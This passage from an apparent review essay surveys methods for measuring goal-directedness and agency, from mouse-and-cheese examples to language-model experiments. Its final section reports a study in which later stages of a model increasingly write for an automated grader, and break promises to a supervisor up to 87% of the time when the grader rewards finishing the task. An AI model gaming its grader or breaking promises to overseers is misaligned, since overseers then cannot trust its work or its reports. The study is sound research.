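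- The score is never negative. It is 0 for a policy that chooses at random, and a policy that is the only optimal one gets the maximum, which is the sum of log *N* over all its decisions.
- A system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect. The mouse can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather.

The first property holds even if we multiply the utility by a negative number, which makes getting the cheese bad. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as the mouse that always finds it. This is because the score measures how unlikely a result would be by accident. A student who gets every question wrong in a long true-or-false test, for example, almost certainly knows the answers. MacDermott and colleagues say we could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, but they leave the sign out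 for simplicity.

The second property makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. The maximum score is 1.39 for two decisions with two options each, and it is higher for longer games, so a mediocre player of a long game can easily outscore the mouse that acts perfectly.

### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know a system's goal, we can choose some target variables, try many utility functions over them and keep the highest score. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can make up a utility function for it like the stone's. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative. But if we leave out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low.

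An observer who suspects a long-term plan can look for evidence of it early on, by scoring the mouse on states in the near future. If the mouse's move can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the mouse's score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge, and 30% of the time a wind blows it an extra square upward. As they made the agent's actions more random, both scores fell towards zero. An agent with an error rate of 10% scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search could find. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9.

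In a second experiment the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. It rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The best score found by searching over utility functions stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better than the true one. The search can therefore correctly detect that an agent has a goal but identify the wrong one. It can also miss the best explanation, as it did with one goal square, where it reached only 34.3 although the true reward scored 37.8.

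The method requires running other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first step can get very different scores if that step leads them into different situations.

### Would it have acted differently?

A clockwork mouse that rolls towards the smell of cheese also scores 0.69, as does a mouse that has worked out where to go, and no record of these trials can distinguish the two. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different kind of test, on which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been any bigger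 if the pipe had been wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit does pass the test, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it.

In a simple example of the test, a mouse starts on the middle square of three, and the floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses the left, the probability is 0.3, so it should choose the right.

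An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time. Choosing the right side then works only 30% of the time, so a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch to the left. Next, the experimenter puts the cheese back and changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The mouse should again switch to the left. If the experimenter makes both changes together, they cancel out and the mouse should choose right. A mouse that chose right in every case would seem to be acting out of habit.

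A third kind of change shows what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter gives out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any, while a mouse that valued the position itself would still respond. Kenton and colleagues use changes like these to label each variable as a decision, a utility or neither.

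The mouse must have a chance to find out about each change. For example, the experimenter can keep the change in place over many trials and observe what the mouse does once it has learned. If the experimenter alters the ice in a single trial without warning, even a clever mouse will choose as before.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. These include that every agent chooses optimally after every change and breaks ties in a fixed way, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any possible way. Few real animals are that consistent, and no experimenter has that much control over them.

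The thermostat rewired to an air conditioner doesn't adapt, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't adapt to one. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, and a program can play brilliant chess without being an agent. Orseau and colleagues would conclude that such a program is an agent.

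The test can reveal influence that a designer has overlooked. Suppose a video site wants to give its recommendation system no reason to change users' opinions, so it rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. If the site built that model from past users' clicks, the predictions depend on how people's opinions shift after they watch recommended videos. If people began to react differently to those videos, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the trained system's policy. By this test, the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

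In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, from "mechanisms", such as the odds that determine where it will be. The definition doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms, so the same causal model can contain an agent or not depending on how the modeller labels its variables. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. In a blog post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest grading adaptation by its speed, how well the system does afterwards and the range of changes it can cope with. For example, a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold adapts faster than a species, which may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

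### Looking inside a network

The methods described so far require a goal to test or experiments on the system's surroundings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure meant to take little enough computation to use on large neural networks. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks every action at random. A policy counts as more goal-directed the higher the ratio of its probability under the first method to its probability under the second. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the first group, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. They also make a comparison using sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, because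 earning such rewards should require looking further ahead.

This definition favours policies that suit many goals, which isn't the same as pursuing a goal. A machine whose only goal was to stay wherever someone put it would get a low ratio, because few random reward functions make staying put the best choice everywhere.

In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was how often a policy stayed where it was, followed by how many other states it could move to. Policies with a goal stayed put less and could move to more states, roughly as we would expect from the theorems about power. The two kinds of policy were harder to tell apart in less structured worlds.

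A harder test used a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on rewards in every state. Xu and Rivera then took policies trained to drive the taxi properly and altered 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings should have dropped, but they hardly changed. They also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped actions while leaving the taxi idle in the same places. The classifiers had probably learned to recognise how often the taxi stayed still.

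Xu and Rivera used the network's internal activity to measure goal-directedness in language models. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 model further on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity. It then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of maths problems, with those given feedback on one token first, ten tokens second and all tokens last.

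The classifier clearly found some trace of how the models were trained, but Xu and Rivera admit that this trace may be a quirk of the training procedure, since all the models were versions of the same one. Training on sparse feedback also doesn't necessarily give a model a goal. Sparse rewards in a game may force a player to plan, but a model that gets feedback on one token is still only learning to predict text, and predicting one token takes no more planning than predicting them all. To validate such a classifier, researchers would need networks already known to be goal-directed or not, which Xu and Rivera say are hard to find outside toy problems.

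### Choosing a method

The four methods need different kinds of access to the system:

| Method | What the observer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and actions, a model of the surroundings, and lists of possible devices and goals | The probability that the system is an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The policy or many records of it, the ability to run other policies, and a choice of target variables | A score of 0 or more |
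| Kenton and colleagues | The ability to change how the surroundings work and let the system adapt | A diagram of decisions and utilities |
| Xu and Rivera | Many systems with a known history of training, and access to the policy or internal activity | A ratio of probabilities |

An observer who can only watch a system, such as a wild animal or a rival company, is limited to something like the first method. Changing the rules of the world and waiting for a system to adapt is easy in a simulation but mostly impossible with a government.

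The first three methods can miss a goal that the observer hasn't thought of. Suppose the mouse on the ice is looking for straw to build a nest, but the observer's diagram includes only cheese. Orseau and colleagues' method would have no suitable goal on its list, and MacDermott and colleagues' score could be close to zero. Moving the cheese would not change the mouse's behaviour, so the causal test could also miss the goal.

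The clockwork mouse appears goal-directed only under methods that rely on a fixed set of circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest correcting this by calculating their score from behaviour under interventions, as in the causal test, but leave the details to future work. For example, an experimenter could reverse the mouse's steering in half the trials and signal when this happens. A mouse that learns to compensate still reaches the cheese every time and scores 0.69. The clockwork mouse reaches it only half the time, and its score drops to 0.

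## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Every measure of goal-directedness described so far requires the observer to choose something first, such as a list of possible goals or a set of variables. Depending on that choice, the same mouse can be classified as an agent or as a mere mechanism. Some researchers conclude that agency exists only relative to a description. Realists reply that describing a system as an agent works only when something inside the system makes it work, and that a poor choice of variables just makes this harder to see.

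### One machine, several readings

Researchers on "as-if" agency study the conditions under which a system can be treated as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, considered only beliefs. They described a machine whose internal state changes with each input. An interpretation of the machine assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about something outside the machine. The interpretation is consistent if the probabilities change according to Bayes's rule whenever an input moves the machine to a new state.

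One of their machines counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. Suppose it has counted 30 heads and 28 tails. On one reading, the machine started with no idea how biased the coin was, and it now gives the next toss a 52% chance of heads. It has practically ruled out a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. On another reading, the machine assumed from the start that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. Each head then triples the odds of the 75% coin and each tail divides them by three, so two extra heads make the odds 9 to 1. Depending on the reading, the same machine in the same state is either 90% sure that the coin strongly favours heads or almost sure that it doesn't. Both readings obey Bayes's rule exactly, and nothing in the machine's internal workings favours either.

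Consistency rules out some readings. If any internal state can follow any other whatever the input, a consistent reading must give the machine the same beliefs in every state. But a consistent reading doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings, so the beliefs it assigns can be false. Virgo and colleagues allow that the wider context, such as what a designer intended, might single out one reading.

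*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals to the interpretation. The machine's outputs must be the best actions according to the beliefs attributed to it and some reward function. The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. By this definition, an agent is a machine together with an interpretation. The counter that solves the tiger problem qualifies, although it stores no probabilities, because each count can be interpreted as a belief about where the tiger is.

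Goals and beliefs can also compensate for each other. Suppose a machine plays the two-door game by listening once and opening the door that the clue points to. We can say that it wants the prize and believes the clue is right 80% of the time, or that it wants to avoid the prize and believes the clue is wrong 80% of the time. When the clue points left, the prize-avoiding machine expects the prize on the right, so it opens the left door. Its behaviour is the best possible under either description.

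McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignored internal states and considered only how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. In their framework, a system's goal is to make some event happen at least once. They proved that every system is the best possible at pursuing some goal in some imagined environment. For a system that never acts at random, there is even a goal that no other behaviour would serve as well. Like the stone's made-up utility function, the reading that guarantees this is trivial, since it attributes to the system a belief that it will lose any chance of success unless it does exactly what it does.

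The goal can also affect which beliefs we attribute to a system. For example, an automatic beacon might send a distress call that has a 90% chance of getting through, without being able to tell whether it did. If the call got through, nothing the beacon does next matters, so it should do whatever would help if the call failed. One observer could say the beacon believes the call failed. Another could say it believes the call probably got through but has nothing more to gain in that case. McGregor and colleagues proved that, for a system with unlimited memory and computing power, pessimistic readings like the first always stay consistent as new information arrives.

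A technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. Orseau and colleagues tried to distinguish them this way. The theorem doesn't refute their method, which can give very little weight to a goal that takes a long list of actions to describe. But the theorem does mean that the method's result depends heavily on the weights, and McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a way to say which readings are better than others.

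### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. They adapt four conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that we must make a choice before we can check each condition, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

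The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we could treat a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two. Agency could still be a fact about a system once we have drawn its boundary, just as the number of people living in a city is a fact once we have drawn the city limits. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

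A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its action, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. Abel and colleagues make this distinction precise using Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The test's results depend on which variables the model contains. If a model of a mouse on ice leaves out how slippery the floor is, an observer can't discover that the mouse responds to it. Adding that variable corrects the mistake, so the choice of variables isn't entirely arbitrary.

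The condition about goals excludes nothing unless we add a further principle, since we could attribute a goal even to a rock, such as convincing everyone that it is a rock. An objective that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what we choose to count as adaptation. A fixed rule that links each temperature to a heater setting is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

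Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because someone has to make it. They themselves suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames, and a frame in which rocks try to convince onlookers doesn't help anyone predict what a rock will do. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so we don't know whether all reasonable frames agree about anything.

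### Goals and irrationality

Suppose the observer has settled the boundary and the variables, understands the environment perfectly and knows what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this is still not enough to work out what the person wants. The observer has to split the person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. For example, if a woman always takes cake when someone offers her cake or fruit, the observer could say that:

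- she wants the cake and picks what she wants most;
- she wants the fruit and picks what she wants least; or
- she wants nothing and takes cake by reflex.

A friend might say instead that she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. All four explanations can fit everything she would ever do, so watching her for longer doesn't help us choose between them.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Since the two together determine the policy, this program can't be much shorter than one that describes the policy alone. The listed explanations come close to that minimum because they need only the policy plus a line or two, such as "reward 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else". The friend's explanation must also specify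 how much the woman cares about her health and when temptation wins. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore seems to mean choosing one that nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language.

Reversing both the rewards and the planner's response to them also leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites, which would be a serious problem for a machine that tries to help. Whatever the machine does, it will fall short of the best possible score on at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour, by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

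People routinely interpret each other's behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. The theorems about extracting world models avoid the problem in a similar way, because the observer knows the agent's goal and assumes that the agent pursues it competently.

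The woman may still have a particular goal, just as a patient may have only one of two viruses that cause the same symptoms. An observer who could look inside her brain might find out whether she compares the cake with the fruit, which would test the reflex explanation. Reversed goals are harder to rule out this way. If a program calculates a number for each option and chooses the lowest, the number could measure how bad the option is, in which case the program sensibly chooses the best one, or how good it is, in which case the program perversely chooses the worst.

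### Missing cheese and black holes

When a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use this and similar cases to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well the system fits the observer's model. They mainly criticise the score of MacDermott and colleagues, which they say would, without a qualification to its definition, make any system goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

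The score already handles the missing cheese, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge, because it is 0 for goals the system can't affect. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. But if nothing the mouse does could be evidence that it wants cheese, equal scores of 0 seem right. Taylor pointed out the real weakness with his example of a torpedo in an empty sea. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese has a goal even if there is no cheese, but it scores 0. To detect the goal, an experimenter would have to put cheese in the grid on some trials.

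Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese. It has only one option, so its score is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

In another case, the cheese becomes a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we set up the model. If the utility is +1 for ending up in the hole, both moves are equally good, so the hypothesis gives each a probability of 1/2, and the score is 0 even for a mouse that always goes left. If the left route is quicker and the utility rewards early arrival, the same mouse scores 0.69. The scores differ because these are different hypotheses about what the mouse wants. Once the modeller has chosen a hypothesis, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

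Their objection about levels of detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, some protein or just an end to its hunger. If every trial uses the same cheddar, all these goals get the same score. The observer can distinguish some of them by varying the trials. If half the trials use cheddar and half use brie, and the mouse always finds the cheese, "any cheese" scores 0.69 but "only cheddar" scores 0.35, because it predicts nothing about the trials with brie. No experiment can separate every pair of goals, so there is a limit to how precisely anyone can state what the mouse wants, though there could still be a fact about whether it wants food at all.

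Some of their other objections are about practical difficulty. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible as the number of possible decisions grows. But a question can have a factual answer that is too hard to calculate, as with the best opening move in chess.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort data points in one of two ways, then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Because the classifiers did no better than chance, Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because sorting data points barely counts as a goal, and Xu and Rivera's classifiers had used internal activity instead of weights.

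### Reasons inside the system

The theorem of McGregor and colleagues assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation. In practice, an observer has seen a few of the chess program's games, and only attributing a goal to it, such as winning, helps predict the next one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that when attributing a goal lets us predict behaviour in new situations, something inside the system must explain why the predictions succeed.

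New situations can also rule out readings. Suppose we put the prize in view of the two-door machine. The prize-seeking and prize-avoiding readings now predict that it will open different doors, but if the machine can only hear, its behaviour won't favour either reading. A person would see the prize and open that door. We could still say that she wants to avoid the prize and misunderstood what she saw, but each new situation would require another false belief. Systems that can do more therefore have fewer plausible readings. The reason inside the system could still be a goal that it represents and plans for, or a large set of reflexes left by evolution, and Shah's point doesn't tell us which.

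Realists who explain agency by inner representations need to say more about how those representations fit together. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, points out that inferring goals from patterns of behaviour guarantees some consistency among them, because we couldn't infer any goals from chaotic behaviour. Goals that a system represents internally may not be consistent. It could represent many goals and plan well for each, yet keep undoing its own progress.

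In *Representation and Agency*, Shea describes someone at a buffet who wants food but also the respect of friends. Someone who gave priority to food one minute and respect the next would probably get little of either. Shea therefore proposes that a system is more of an agent if it has better ways of keeping its goals consistent and of pursuing them. The more complex its ways of choosing actions, the more it needs this unity of purpose.

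Shea describes what a realist account should include but doesn't argue that realism is correct. An opponent can still ask what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that Shea's earlier theory of representation gives a definite answer only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. If Egan is right, we can't avoid the observer's choices by looking inside a system, because interpreting what we find requires similar choices. A system may also have no separate representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice's brains tracked the animals' progress through a task, and conclude that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

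Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. A functional kind is a category, such as clocks, whose members share a function rather than a material, so both organisms and machines can be agents. On this account, the thermostat is presumably not an agent, but the chess program is, because it works out the consequences of moves it never makes.

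This is a realist account only if the system actually does the modelling. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine without outputs can be consistently interpreted as modelling the effects of its actions. Extracting a model from the system's policy isn't enough either, since the system may not use that model. As with Shea's proposal, the evidence would have to come from inside the system.

### Attributed goals and experience

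If agency depends on how an observer interprets a system, it is very unlikely to be the same thing as experience. A toothache doesn't depend on how anyone describes the person who has it. When the two-door machine finds the prize, it succeeds under one interpretation of its goal and fails under the other. If satisfaction depended on the attributed goal, the same event would both please and disappoint the machine. This argument assumes that experience doesn't depend on interpretation, which some philosophers might dispute.

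A system that can be described as if it were an agent doesn't necessarily lack experience. People can be described this way too. For example, a woman can be described as wanting fruit and always picking what she wants least, and she certainly feels things. Since everything can be described as an agent in some way, such a description is no evidence for or against experience.

The realist accounts don't make experience part of agency either, but the mechanisms they identify might turn out to involve it. For example, someone who weighs food against respect needs information about both to be available for the same decision. That availability is part of what Block meant by access consciousness, but it doesn't necessarily involve experience.

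## Do current AI systems pursue goals in this sense?

Most of the AI systems companies now sell as agents are large language models running in a loop. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Surrounding software, often called a scaffold, gives the model a task in words. When the model writes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as more text. The model then writes its next action. In POMDP terms, the text so far is the history of observations and actions, and the model and scaffold together make up the policy.

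Researchers and companies disagree about which of these systems to call agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a language model without memory, because such a model does not pursue goals from one interaction to the next. We can test whether these systems select actions for their effect on an objective, whatever we call them.

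### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and doesn't apply it. The score of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't separate the two, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that hardly tries can both score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

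*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model with limited abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues' tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know their heights but can measure any block repeatedly, with a typical error of 10% each time. To find *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors on a separate task, estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks that seem tallest.

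With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. They beat the random average by 1.5 cm, when the model's measuring ability would allow 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

In another task, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it has to build the towers step by step, while random actions replace 20% of its own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task adds unknown block heights to all this. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness.

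Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, generated a comment that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. An expected utility maximiser would have kept measuring, since the task did not penalise extra measurements.

The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the decline. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement fell far short of closing the gap.

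The method assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If they don't, *R*\* is too low and the score is too high. The method also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be efficiently pursuing brevity instead, if its developers trained it to keep its answers short. The eight models are also long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

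### Maps and plans inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Arghal and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

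The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest, and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success did not come from a habit such as drifting right.

In another version, a locked door blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it can handle an instrumental subgoal, at least when the prompt explains what keys and doors do. When there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

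The researchers looked for an internal map by training a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls. On 11 by 11 grids, a simpler probe was right 39% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger one. The model may store the information in a complicated form, or the larger probe may have computed part of the map itself.

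If a model's map of the grid is inaccurate, it could make moves that are wrong on the real grid but sensible on the map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues attribute these to a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so even a random move would often fit a mistaken map. In mazes, where fewer moves fit, the share was only 37%. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded grid. The decoded grid predicted them better when several positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to fit.

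A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probe got the first move right 42% of the time and the first five all right 7% of the time. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more. Random guesses would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. But paths often run straight, so guessing the same move five times would also beat random guessing, and the result is only modest evidence of a plan.

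Arghal and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity to simulate the model or the goal being on a different square. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the text describes the grid or just before the model gives its move. The moves therefore depend on information about the grid, as they must for the model to find its way, but we don't know whether they depend on the map that the probe decoded.

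### What the length of a task shows

The non-profit METR tests AI agents on more realistic tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures the length of a task by how long human experts take to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

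GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

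Completing long tasks is evidence of agency because it is hard to do without keeping to a goal. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have more trouble with sequences of actions than with single steps. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it succeeds only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 90% of the time. Noticing a mistake and finding another way to the same result is what biologists meant by persistence and plasticity.

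METR would not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

METR's time horizon can't define agency, because it depends on how long tasks take people and not on how the system selects its actions. A calculator can do sums that would take a person a week without having any goal. A mouse looking for cheese does have a goal, but it would fail all of METR's tasks.

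The numbers are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There is less evidence about the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for others.

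Most of the tasks also have results that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may also reflect training, since developers find it hard to reward success they can't easily check.

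### Which objective?

A model that completes a long programming task could be trying to give the user what she wants or trying to pass the tests that will check the program. The difference matters when the tests are flawed. Developers train models for such work with reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader to score the model's attempts.

A model trained using a score need not want a high score. AIXI receives its reward as an input and plans to get more of it. A language model need not observe its score, because the training software can use the score to alter the network from outside. This strengthens whatever produced the successful behaviour, whether or not the network represents the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, which learned to recognise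 the hospital that had taken them. It got the right answers in training without recognising the disease, much as the CoinRun agent got the coin by going to the end of the level.

Training could still teach a model to please the grader, because that earns a high score on almost any task. If the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that shares the developers' aims. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, much as Kenton and colleagues would change the ice in the mouse example.

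Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents need to describe both parties, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. The researchers avoided putting this information in a prompt because a model might recognise it as a test.

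The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified which party each model was trained to please, but on three of the four sets of coding tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four saved stages of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages followed the grader more, while conflicts that did not involve the grader came out much the same throughout. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The results depended on what the documents had taught it:

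| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

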